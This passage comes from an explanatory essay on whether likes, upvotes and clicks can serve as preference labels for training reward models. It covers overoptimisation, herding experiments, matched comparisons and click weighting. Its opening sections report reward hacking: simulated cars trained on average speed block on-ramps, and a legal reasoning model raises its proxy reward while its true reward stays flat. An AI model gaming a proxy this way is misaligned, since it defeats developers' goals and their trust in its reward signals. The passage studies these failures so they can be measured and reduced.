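They also worked out, under simplifying assumptions, how much a developer would gain by periodically collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy. Splitting the optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. Fresh likes would help a proxy score new kinds of text, but they would be as biased towards outrage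 as the old ones.

### What later research changed

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. It used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for true quality.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward under some base pattern of behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than under that base. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. A system trained to maximise average speed had the cars block the on-ramps, so highway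 traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Similarly, a correlation between likes and quality among existing posts is little evidence that likes will track quality in posts a model writes to get likes.

They also prove a lower bound on the true gain. With all gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour departs from the base. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores are normal and r is 0.3, the bound guarantees an improvement for the best of two but not for the best of three. At r = 0.5 the guarantee extends to the best of five, and at r = 0.8 to about the best of 20. This is a worst case, and harder selection will often help anyway, as it does in the table of correlations. But a developer who knows only that the correlation is 0.3 has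 no guarantee beyond choosing between two options.

The bound suggests penalising χ² instead of KL divergence, because χ² punishes very unusual outputs much more heavily. In the language model experiment, optimising the proxy with no penalty reduced the true reward from the original model's 16.4 to 9.2. Optimising with the best KL penalty instead raised it to 16.8, and with the best χ² penalty to 16.9. The choice of penalty made almost no difference there, but χ² had a clearer advantage in some of the other simulations.

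Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push a proxy given the amount of data behind it. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Pushing K far beyond log M therefore risks overoptimisation for no benefit. Data also has steeply diminishing returns: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

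They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when random error changed 33.6% of the labels. This is encouraging for anyone with millions of noisy votes, but it doesn't extend to votes that favour outrage, because the errors in the test were random by design.

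With a badly chosen proxy, the true reward may not rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero.

### When proxy data can help

Biased data can still be useful if a developer also has a little accurate data. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a large proxy dataset reduces the amount of expert data a model needs.

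In one thought experiment, a model has many prescriptions from student doctors and a few from an experienced doctor. Two patients in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student blames stress and gives both of them painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a morning headache can be a sign of a tumour and orders blood tests for both. The student chooses the wrong treatment but correctly groups the two cases together. A model can learn from the students which cases are alike, and then needs only a few expert prescriptions to learn how to treat each group.

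Four conditions make this work:

- The expert and the proxy group cases in the same way. Two cases that get the same response from one also get the same response from the other.
- Every response that the expert gives is one that the proxy gives to some case, even if it is the wrong case.
- A fairly short list of numbers is enough to describe all these responses.
- If the proxy responds almost identically to two cases, the expert's responses to them aren't wildly different.

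The model first learns from the proxy data, and then a small added component, trained on the expert data, converts the proxy's responses into the expert's. This approach needs less expert data because the list is short. In Zhu and colleagues' bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error multiplies the expert data required by 2^(D+2), where D is the number of dimensions the model has to learn. That factor is 16 for two dimensions and over 4 million for 20. Some expert data is always necessary, because a model trained only on proxy data will learn to imitate the proxy, however much of that data it has.

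A poster by Zhu and colleagues gives a simple case that meets the conditions, in which the proxy's preferences are a weaker version of the expert's. If the expert chooses among three answers 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, the proxy might choose them 49%, 31% and 20% of the time. Voters who broadly agree with experts but are less sure would fit this case, and their votes would be very useful.

Engagement from the general public probably fails the conditions wherever accuracy matters. A true rumour and a false one can be equally exciting, so readers share both, while a fact-checker would respond to them in opposite ways. This violates the first and last conditions. Zhu and colleagues don't expect the first to hold for medical questions if the raters are crowd workers with no medical background, or the last to hold for ordinary crowdsourcing or for raters who try to cheat. Public likes come from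 a similar crowd, including some people who cheat.

Votes on a forum where surgeons discuss surgery are more likely to meet the conditions, as are votes on jokes, where immediate appeal matters most. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so votes that fail them may still be somewhat useful. A developer can test the grouping condition with modest effort by taking pairs of posts that voters treat alike and asking a few experts whether they would also treat them alike.

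## Randomised experiments on how earlier votes change later ones

Averaging over thousands of votes cancels random errors only if people vote independently, but on most sites they can see the current score before they vote. Researchers call it herding when seeing earlier votes changes how people vote. Herding can turn chance early votes into a large lead, and collecting more votes on the same post won't necessarily undo it.

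Ordinary voting records can't show how much herding there is. Comments with high scores tend to attract more upvotes, but Taylor (2013) points out in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they may simply be good comments. To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the content fixed and randomly vary the count that people see.

### The Music Lab experiment

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in all, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Each time, a random fifth of the visitors saw no download counts. The researchers split the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Each world's counts started from zero, and visitors saw only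 the counts from their own world. In the first run, the songs appeared in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

The same songs competed for downloads eight separate times, once in each world. The independent group's downloads show what these visitors liked when they didn't know what others had chosen. Salganik and colleagues call this a song's quality, but it measures collective preference.

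In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so herding made success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second run, where popular songs also had the best positions. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

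The song "Lockdown" is weak evidence of herding on its own. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, each world recorded only about 17 to 21 downloads per song, so the middle of the ranking would have varied by chance even without herding. The comparison with random halves of the independent group is better evidence, because those halves were subject to the same kind of chance variation.

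Quality still mattered, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five, nearly five times what it would have been if success were random.

### How a small lead grows

A simple model shows how votes gained by luck can lead to more votes. Two equally good posts, A and B, start with one vote each, and each new vote goes to a post with probability equal to its current share of the votes. This is like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

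The first new vote is equally likely to go to A or B. If A gets it, A leads by 2 to 1 and has a 2/3 chance of getting the next vote. A therefore gets both of the first two new votes with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B also has a 1/3 chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for one each. The pattern continues, so after any number of new votes every possible split is equally likely.

In the long run, A's share of the votes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two times out of three, it ends up below 1/3 or above 2/3, which gives one post at least twice as many votes as the other. If 1,000 people had each chosen by tossing a coin instead, A's share would have been between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

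This process is called cumulative advantage, and the earliest votes matter most. The post that gets the first new vote finishes ahead three times out of four. Once there are 100 votes, the shares have nearly settled. If A has 70 of them, its final share will probably be between 61% and 79%.

### Whether early luck wears off

Voters in the urn model have no opinions of their own. If instead half of the voters copy the crowd in this way and the other half judge for themselves, preferring A by 60% to 40%, A's share drifts towards 60% regardless of the early votes. On average, the remaining distortion halves each time the number of votes quadruples. If 80% of voters copy, halving the distortion takes 32 times as many votes, and most posts will have dropped out of sight by then.

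A wrong lead can also last forever if the copiers all vote for whichever post is ahead, instead of copying in proportion to the votes. If half of the voters do this, post A settles at 80% of the votes if it gets ahead early and at 30% if it falls behind, even though most independent voters prefer it.

The Music Lab participants behaved more like the first case. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. The later half matched it better in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs were in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the most popular came first. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed visitors a reversed popularity ranking. Songs falsely shown as popular gained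 some real popularity, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in place of people. They generated 48 new songs and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each model played thousands of listeners with different tastes, who picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Only some of these listeners saw earlier recommendation counts.

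The models herded more than people had. Measured by KL divergence, their recommendations differed from their independent choices about nine times as much as people's downloads had when songs were listed in random order, and four times as much when popular songs came first. In the popularity-ordered worlds, early errors did not consistently shrink.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when popular songs came first, so newer models may do better still on this task. Reading lyrics also differs from listening to music, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, anyone who uses language models as judges has good reason not to show them each other's scores.

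### One random vote

The Music Lab changed what people saw throughout a visit. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested a much smaller change on a real site where users vote on news stories and comments. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or nothing.

An extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the final score by 25% on average. The mean score on the site was only 1.9, according to Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review, so the average gain was about half a vote. Some comments gained far more, and those with the extra upvote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

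Downvotes hardly changed the final score. They attracted further downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. Watts, who was not involved in the study, suggested that the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes might reflect a general habit of voting positively on that site. MIT News reported that herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

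Experiments on Reddit gave a different pattern. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that took the newest post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A second program did the same with new comments under posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, Glenski and Weninger recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

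| Experiment | Items | Effect of a random upvote | Effect of a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37% |

Exposure is the most likely explanation for the difference. The site in the first experiment listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed the number beside a comment but not its place. Reddit ranks posts by votes, so an upvote moves a post up the list, where more people see it and vote on it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. The 11% gain therefore combines herding with extra exposure, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of it to exposure. These Reddit experiments can't separate the two effects. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment* takes a statistical approach to this problem.

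Exposure may also explain why downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit. By default the site showed only the top 200 comments under a post, so in a long thread one downvote could push a new comment out of view. People who might have upvoted it would then not have seen it. Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position, so they couldn't check this.

The averages are also a poor guide to a typical post, because at least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less while a few reached the thousands. An upvoted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000. For comments, the average gain from an upvote was too small to distinguish from chance, but upvoted and untouched comments did differ in tests that compared the whole range of scores. An upvote therefore probably had some effect on comments, though a weaker one than on posts.

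Voters don't seem to notice that earlier votes influence them. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

### Changed votes and changed opinions

People may upvote a comment that others have upvoted because they have started to like it more, or just to go along with the crowd. Muchnik and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations by following the same users over time. Taylor reports little evidence that the added votes attracted a different type of voter. Users changed the proportion of upvotes they gave, which he and Aral describe as a change of opinion.

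But the experiment recorded only votes, which don't show why people changed their ratings. Aral recalls that he meant to give a New York restaurant three stars on Yelp after eating there, but gave it four after seeing a five-star review that praised the ginger dressing and the prices. The review may have reminded him of something he did value, or it may have embarrassed him out of a lower rating. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask people again later, in private and with no score in view, and these experiments didn't do that.

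In the first run of the Music Lab experiment, visitors who saw download counts downloaded 30% of the songs they listened to, compared with 29% in the independent group. In the second run the figures were 40% and 39%. Seeing the counts hardly changed how readily people downloaded overall, so the counts probably mainly steered them towards different songs. These totals can't rule out a change in liking, though, because people may have judged popular songs more generously and unpopular ones more harshly.

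In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 people took turns choosing a small black-and-white image from a set of up to 12, editing it and adding the result to the set. In half of the sets, participants could see how often earlier participants had chosen each image. Visible counts made success more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 (0 means every image does equally well, and close to 1 means one image gets nearly all the choices).

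A statistical model of the choices suggested that people who followed the counts would mostly have chosen at random otherwise. Choices based on the image itself were about as common with counts as without. If votes work the same way, herding mainly affects people who have no strong view. However, the researchers had asked participants to make images that others would pick, which gave them their own reason to follow the crowd.

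The counts also affected what people made. Participants who saw the counts changed fewer pixels and were less likely to turn an image into something new. Separate raters found their images less attractive and less creative for roughly the first 48 of 60 rounds, after which the gap shrank and may have reversed. A reward model can learn only from the posts people write, so popularity counts can narrow its training data even when every vote is sincere.

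### What herding does to preference labels

When a developer turns votes into preference pairs, herding usually distorts the size of an item's lead more than it changes which item is ahead. A pair with one of the best Music Lab songs and one of the worst would nearly always get the right label, whichever world it came from, but two songs from the middle of the ranking could easily get different labels in different worlds.

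The size of a lead is much less reliable. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) argues that once voters defer to earlier votes, the margin no longer counts independent judgements one for one. A score of 500, for example, may reflect only a few dozen independent judgements. Deferring has this effect even if it is sensible, as it may be for a reader who knows little about the subject.

Discarding pairs with close scores is therefore less of a safeguard than it would be if people voted independently. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs in which one post has at least twice the votes of the other. With independent votes, this rule would remove nearly all pairs of equally good posts once they had a few hundred votes. In the urn model, it keeps two thirds of those pairs, and which post in each is labelled as better is random.

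More data can still help if it covers more posts, because the luck of the early votes is random error that averages out across many pairs of posts. Extra votes on the same pair won't remove that error. More pairs won't help either if the early voters share the same tastes. If a forum's first voters are usually its keenest members, herding will amplify their preferences across posts, and a reward model will learn those preferences as if they were everyone's.

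Votes that people cast before they can see a score are better evidence of what they prefer. In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, to reduce bandwagon voting. A developer could give more weight to votes from that period, but if the site still sorts comments by their hidden scores, voters can infer much about a comment's score from its position.

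## Matched comparisons that control for audience size and timing

Post A has 50,000 views and 500 likes, and post B has 2,000 views and 60 likes. A has about eight times as many likes, but dividing by views puts B ahead by three to one. That can mislead too, because fans react more often than strangers, as they did on Digg, and a small audience may consist mainly of fans. The figures might break down like this:

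| Viewers | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Fans of the author | 250 likes from 5,000 views (5%) | 58 likes from 1,450 views (4%) |
| Strangers | 250 likes from 45,000 views (0.56%) | 2 likes from 550 views (0.36%) |
| Everyone | 500 likes from 50,000 views (1%) | 60 likes from 2,000 views (3%) |

A did better among both fans and strangers. B has the higher overall rate only because nearly three quarters of its viewers were fans. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A platform that knows who the fans are can avoid it by comparing rates within each group. Outside researchers usually can't, and often don't have the number of views. Some have instead looked for pairs of posts that went out to much the same audience, so they can compare engagement counts directly.

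### Same author, same link

Twitter users often posted the same link twice in different words. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, used such pairs to test whether wording affects how many people retweet a message. Both tweets in a pair went to roughly the same followers and concerned the same article, so audience and topic can't explain much of the difference in retweets. Twitter still listed tweets strictly by time, so no ranking algorithm favoured one over the other.

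Tan and colleagues collected 1.77 million pairs, but timing could still have affected the results, since followers might ignore the second tweet as old news. To measure this, they used another 632,000 pairs in which an author had posted the same text twice, with only the spacing changed. Identical tweets should do equally well, so any consistent gap must come from something other than the wording. The gap was smallest when the author had more than 5,000 followers and posted the second tweet within 12 hours of the first. For those pairs, the two retweet counts had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.31 for the rest of the identical pairs.

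The researchers then kept only the pairs that met both conditions. They dropped the half with the most similar wording, then kept the 5% at each end of the remainder, where one tweet had clearly outperformed the other. That left 11,404 pairs, and they later collected another 1,770 for a final test.

For a sample of 100 pairs of tweets, 106 people recruited online guessed which tweet in each pair others would be more likely to retweet. The average person was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The majority choice among the 39 guesses for each pair was right 73% of the time. A classifier that used the tweets' words and features such as length and resemblance to newspaper headlines reached 66.5% accuracy on the main set and 65.6% on the new pairs.

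Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on unmatched tweets, using the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted in a large sample, regardless of author or topic. They included each author's follower count and the time of posting. The classifier distinguished popular tweets from unpopular ones with 98.8% accuracy. On the matched pairs its accuracy was about 55%, so very little of what it had learned helped in choosing between two wordings of the same message.

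Removing the follower count and retraining did not help, probably because the text itself reveals a good deal about the author and the topic. The words that counted most in a tweet's favour included "bieber", "teen" and "sale". A reward model trained on raw like counts could go wrong in the same way even if its only input is text.

Even in matched pairs, people retweeted for reasons other than liking a tweet. Tweets that contained "please" or "retweet" tended to beat their partners, though probably few readers enjoyed them more for it. The pairs show which wording gets more retweets from a given audience, which may not be the wording that audience preferred to read. They also exaggerate how much wording matters in general, because the researchers discarded the 90% of suitable pairs in which the two tweets did about equally well.

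### Same community, same minute

Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, matched posts by time instead of author. They studied six Reddit communities where people share captioned pictures. In r/aww, which is for cute animals, posts submitted around 6 a.m. Eastern time had an average score of about 64, compared with about 93 for posts submitted around 7 a.m. Some of this 45% gap may come from who is awake to post at each hour, but the gap is large enough to hide many differences in appeal. Average scores also varied with the day of the week and rose over the years.

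Dividing each post's score by the average for its hour corrects poorly for timing, as Hessel and colleagues explain, because a few hits dominate the average. A post's corrected score then depends on whether it happened to share its hour with a hit. Suppose a post scores 50 and nine others in the same hour score 20 each. The average is 23, so the post's corrected score is 2.2. If one of the nine had scored 3,000, the average would be 321 and the post's corrected score would be 0.16.

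A one-hour window is also too long for r/aww, where expected scores change a lot between 6 and 7 a.m., and too short for small communities. In r/FoodPorn, a food photography community, only 44% of posts had at least five posts in their window to average over.

The researchers therefore paired each post with another that appeared in the same community at nearly the same time. In r/aww and r/pics, the two were at most 30 seconds apart, and 15 seconds on average. Smaller communities needed wider windows, up to two hours for r/FoodPorn. The researchers kept only pairs in which one post led by at least 20 points and had at least twice the other's score, which left about 119,000 pairs. A model given only the posting times picked the higher-scoring post 50% to 51% of the time, so the pairing had removed nearly all of the effect of timing.

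People who looked at the pictures and captions picked the higher-scoring post between 60% and 73% of the time, depending on the community. These figures are rough, because there were only 20 pairs per community and the margin of error was about six percentage points. In one pair, 83% of the participants wrongly chose a cute rabbit, which had scored 10, over an out-of-focus duck captioned "My brother got a duck yesterday", which had scored 115.

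Hessel and colleagues then compared models based on a post's picture and caption with models based on its author's record in the community, such as how often they had posted and how well their earlier posts had done.

| Community | Accuracy from picture and caption | Accuracy from author's record |
|---|---|---|
| r/aww | 67.1% | 56.3% |
| r/pics | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| r/cats | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| r/MakeupAddiction | 67.7% | 60.9% |
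| r/FoodPorn | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| r/RedditLaqueristas (nail art) | 66.4% | 68.4% |

Content was the better guide in every community except nail art, where the author's record is hard to interpret. Regulars there may get votes because people recognise them, which would be a confound, or because they have become good at painting nails. The researchers could not separate status from experience. If the explanation is skill, controlling for the author would remove part of what the votes are supposed to measure.

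They matched posts on time but not on author because matching on both would have left too little data. At least 75% of posts in r/pics came from people who had deleted their accounts or had posted only once. Each added condition makes the comparison fairer but leaves a smaller, less typical sample. Tan and colleagues set several conditions and kept about one in 155 of their original pairs. Matching also cannot remove the luck of the first few votes, which herding can then magnify, because even posts that appear 15 seconds apart may be seen by different first voters.

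### Early comments and position

Comments under the same post share a topic and roughly the same audience, but comparing their vote counts can be misleading because an early comment can collect votes for hours before a late one is posted.

If ten comments are posted one at a time, and after each one a person votes for a comment chosen at random from those posted so far, the first comment will receive an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 of the ten votes, and the last will receive an average of 0.1. The first comment averages 29 times as many votes as the last, even though none of the votes reflect a preference.

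In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) compared a simulation with real votes on 3.16 million comments, posted under about 96,000 posts in Reddit's mental health forums. Simulated voters arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments available. Early comments did well in the simulation, but even better in the real votes. The researchers think the extra advantage comes from position, since early comments tend to sit higher on the page. Herding, where voters follow earlier votes, could produce the same pattern, and the two can't be separated with this data.

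Higher quality doesn't explain the advantage of early comments, at least as measured by ChatGPT-4's ratings. Ye and colleagues had it rate every comment from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice. Comments from the first half hour had lower average ratings than comments from the second half hour.

The correlation between a comment's rank by upvotes and its overall rating from the model was about 0.08 in the expected direction. The most upvoted comment under a post had an average rating of 5.63, while the comment the model rated highest averaged 7.83, or 39% more. That gap overstates how much better the top comment could be, because the highest of several dozen ratings is probably partly due to error. A language model's idea of empathy may also differ from that of someone reading the forum at a bad moment. Still, a correlation of 0.08 is very low if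 votes are supposed to reflect the quality of advice.

Comments in the top tenth by rank had lower ratings than those in the next tenth. Reddit breaks ties in favour of the older comment, and when Ye and colleagues broke them at random, the top tenth had the higher ratings. Preference pairs built from the order of comments on the page, instead of their scores, will therefore include some that only reflect who posted first.

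Early comments have an advantage even on sites that don't rank by votes. Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, analysed 61 million comments on the Guardian's website, which listed them chronologically. Earlier comments received more upvotes and replies. Risch and Krestel attribute this to exposure, since most readers never go past the first page.

Their correction adjusts for both the article's popularity and the comment's position. For the first ten comments on each article, they calculated each comment's share of the ten comments' total upvotes. They then compared that share with those of comments in the same position under other articles. A third comment that gets 20% of the upvotes counts as a success if third comments usually get less.

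After this correction, a model given only the text could tell the most successful tenth of comments from the least successful tenth 71% of the time. Comment length alone gave 61%. The method assumes that comments posted third are, on average, as good as those posted tenth. If people who rush to comment tend to write worse comments, the correction will hide that.

When comparing comments under the same post, a developer can keep only the pairs in which the later comment has the higher score, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

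### How well popularity tracks quality

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to measure how much these advantages distort the final ranking. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the same number of users saw every article and nobody could see earlier votes. The independent group in the Music Lab experiment provided a similar measure for songs.

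Exposure can greatly affect an article's score on Hacker News, a technology news site that divides its main list into pages of 30 articles. Stoddard selected articles that entered the list with exactly three upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. The page where each one started depended on what else was in the list at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

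To estimate quality for all the articles, he recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks and fitted the model

expected votes in ten minutes = e^(quality + position + age + current score)

where each term in the exponent is an effect that the model estimates from the data. It can separate quality from position because articles move up and down. If an article gets half as many votes after dropping ten places, and other articles lose about as many when they drop, the model attributes the loss to position. Stoddard tested the approach on data from the Music Lab worlds where people saw download counts. Apart from a constant factor, its estimates closely matched how often people downloaded each song in the independent group.

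The correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. If quality and score both followed bell curves, ranking by score would correctly order roughly 70% to 80% of random pairs by quality. That is much better than one might expect from the Hacker News comparison, and it surprised Stoddard.

The true figures may be lower. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so a lucky run of votes can raise both. More importantly, the analysis leaves out articles that nobody noticed. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only about 1,500 reached the main list. Stoddard also cites Gilbert's finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted and ignored before they succeeded. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that people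 like a post, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't. In a preference pair, this tends to make the winner's label more trustworthy than the loser's.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Search engines have the same problem with clicks. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, tracked students' eye movements and found that the students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when their summaries were less relevant. The researchers also swapped the first two results for some students and reversed the first ten for others. The first link still got the most clicks, one of the researchers says in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007).

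Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, found that clicks are biased and hard to interpret as absolute judgements, but give reasonably accurate comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, they probably prefer the third. Such comparisons can only favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

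A more general solution is to weight each click by the inverse of the chance that the user saw the result. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed this method for training search engines. If users always look at the first result but look at the tenth only one time in ten, a click on the tenth result counts as ten clicks. To evaluate a new ranking, they calculate

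cost = (1/n) × sum over all clicks of (new rank of the clicked result / p)

where n is the number of searches and p is the chance that the user looked at the position where the click happened. A lower cost means that the new ranking puts the results people wanted nearer the top. In the simplest version of the model, people click on a relevant result whenever they see it, so a relevant result gets a click with probability p. Each click adds 1/p to its weight, and p × 1/p = 1. On average, every relevant result therefore counts exactly once, wherever it appeared.

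The method needs good estimates of p, which Joachims and colleagues obtained with a small experiment. On a search engine for scientific articles, they swapped the top result with one at a random position down to the 21st. If a result gets 12% as many clicks in the 21st position as a similar result gets at the top, p for that position is 12% of p for the top. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every p by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

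They then trained one ranking system with the weights and another without them, and used clicks from users to compare the two. The weighted system won 95 searches and lost 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. Both differences were statistically significant, though a few hundred searches on one specialised site is a small test.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier. Suppose 1,000 people visit a page. Post A, at the top, gets 50 clicks, and post B, in tenth place, where p is 0.1, gets 8. After weighting, B leads by 80 to 50. But B's total comes from only eight clicks, and the standard error of its 30-point lead is about 29, so the lead could easily be due to chance. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the unweighted system did better when there was little data, but only the weighted system kept improving as more arrived.

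A common compromise is to set a minimum for p, say 0.05, so that no click counts more than 20 times. This brings back some bias but reduces noise. It also limits the harm from underestimating p, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the true chance is 0.1, an estimate of 0.2 makes a click count half as much as it should, which is tolerable. Without the minimum, an estimate of 0.01 would make it count ten times as much as it should, and a few such clicks could dominate the result.

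Weighting can't correct for a post that nobody saw, because the method requires p to be above zero for everything that users would want. The ignored articles on Hacker News fail that condition or come close. The method is also mainly useful to platforms, since someone who downloads public like counts can't swap posts around to measure the effect.

Even perfect estimates of p would correct only for whether people saw an item. The proof by Joachims and colleagues allows for mistaken clicks, as long as people are more likely to click on a relevant result they see than on an irrelevant one. Clickbait can break that condition, and so can trust in the search engine, which leads people to click on a result because it is at the top.

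*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public test of these corrections. It compared several corrections for position, including inverse weighting, using parts of a dataset released by Baidu, the Chinese search company. The full dataset contains 1.2 billion search sessions and expert judgements of how relevant nearly 400,000 results were. Position clearly affected clicks, and the corrections made clicks easier to predict, but they did not reliably improve rankings by the experts' standard. The choice of training objective and input features made a much larger difference.

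One explanation is that position isn't the main reason clicks and expert judgements disagree. People click on what looks interesting in a short summary, while experts judge whether a page answers the question. Experts also have to guess what a user meant by a few typed words, so their judgements aren't a perfect standard either. Whichever is closer to what users want, better click prediction alone doesn't show that a correction works.

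### Who does the voting

These methods control for what people had a chance to see, but not for who votes on it. After Risch and Krestel corrected for position, the most upvoted comments on the Guardian's political articles still mentioned Labour more often, and the Conservatives less often, than the least upvoted ones. In a survey after the 2017 general election, 73% of the site's readers said they had voted Labour and 8% Conservative.

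Even within a community, a small minority casts most of the votes. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that fills a community's feed with posts that selected members would probably upvote. Its training data were nearly two million Reddit votes from users who had chosen to make their votes public. The most active 10% of these users cast 86% of the votes. People who publish their votes may be unusual, so the figure for Reddit as a whole could differ.

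When voting is this unequal, a post can easily win most of the votes even though most people prefer the other one. If 70% of the active tenth, who cast 86% of the votes, prefer post X to post Y, but only 40% of everyone else do, then X gets 0.86 × 70% + 0.14 × 40% = 66% of the votes, although only 43% of the community prefers it.

He and colleagues compensated by giving less weight to votes from people who voted more often. This stops the most active users from dominating the training data, but the data still lacks the opinions of people who never vote. Their model also learned which users tend to agree with each other. It predicted individual users' votes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for assuming that each person would side with the majority.

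The relationship between upvotes and comments also depends on who is voting. Moltbook is a site like Reddit where only AI agents are meant to post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the site's first eight months, covering 4.2 million posts and about 185,000 active agents. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grow with the number of comments to the power of 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about 6.2 times as many upvotes.

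De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected all of them. Large discussions did not attract a bigger share of downvotes, which made up only 0.31% of all votes. The researchers also could not explain the pattern by the author's standing, by upvotes tapering off before comments do, or by contentious topics that provoke argument without approval. The cause remains unknown. They also can't verify how independently the agents act, since people write the agents' instructions and can intervene. Spam bots had flooded some threads so heavily that the researchers had to exclude about half of all stored comments.

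If the pattern is real, a rule for estimating upvotes from comments that works on Reddit will fail on Moltbook, even though the two sites have nearly the same design. It would overestimate the upvotes on a long discussion by about 60% for each tenfold increase in length.

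## Reward models trained on upvotes

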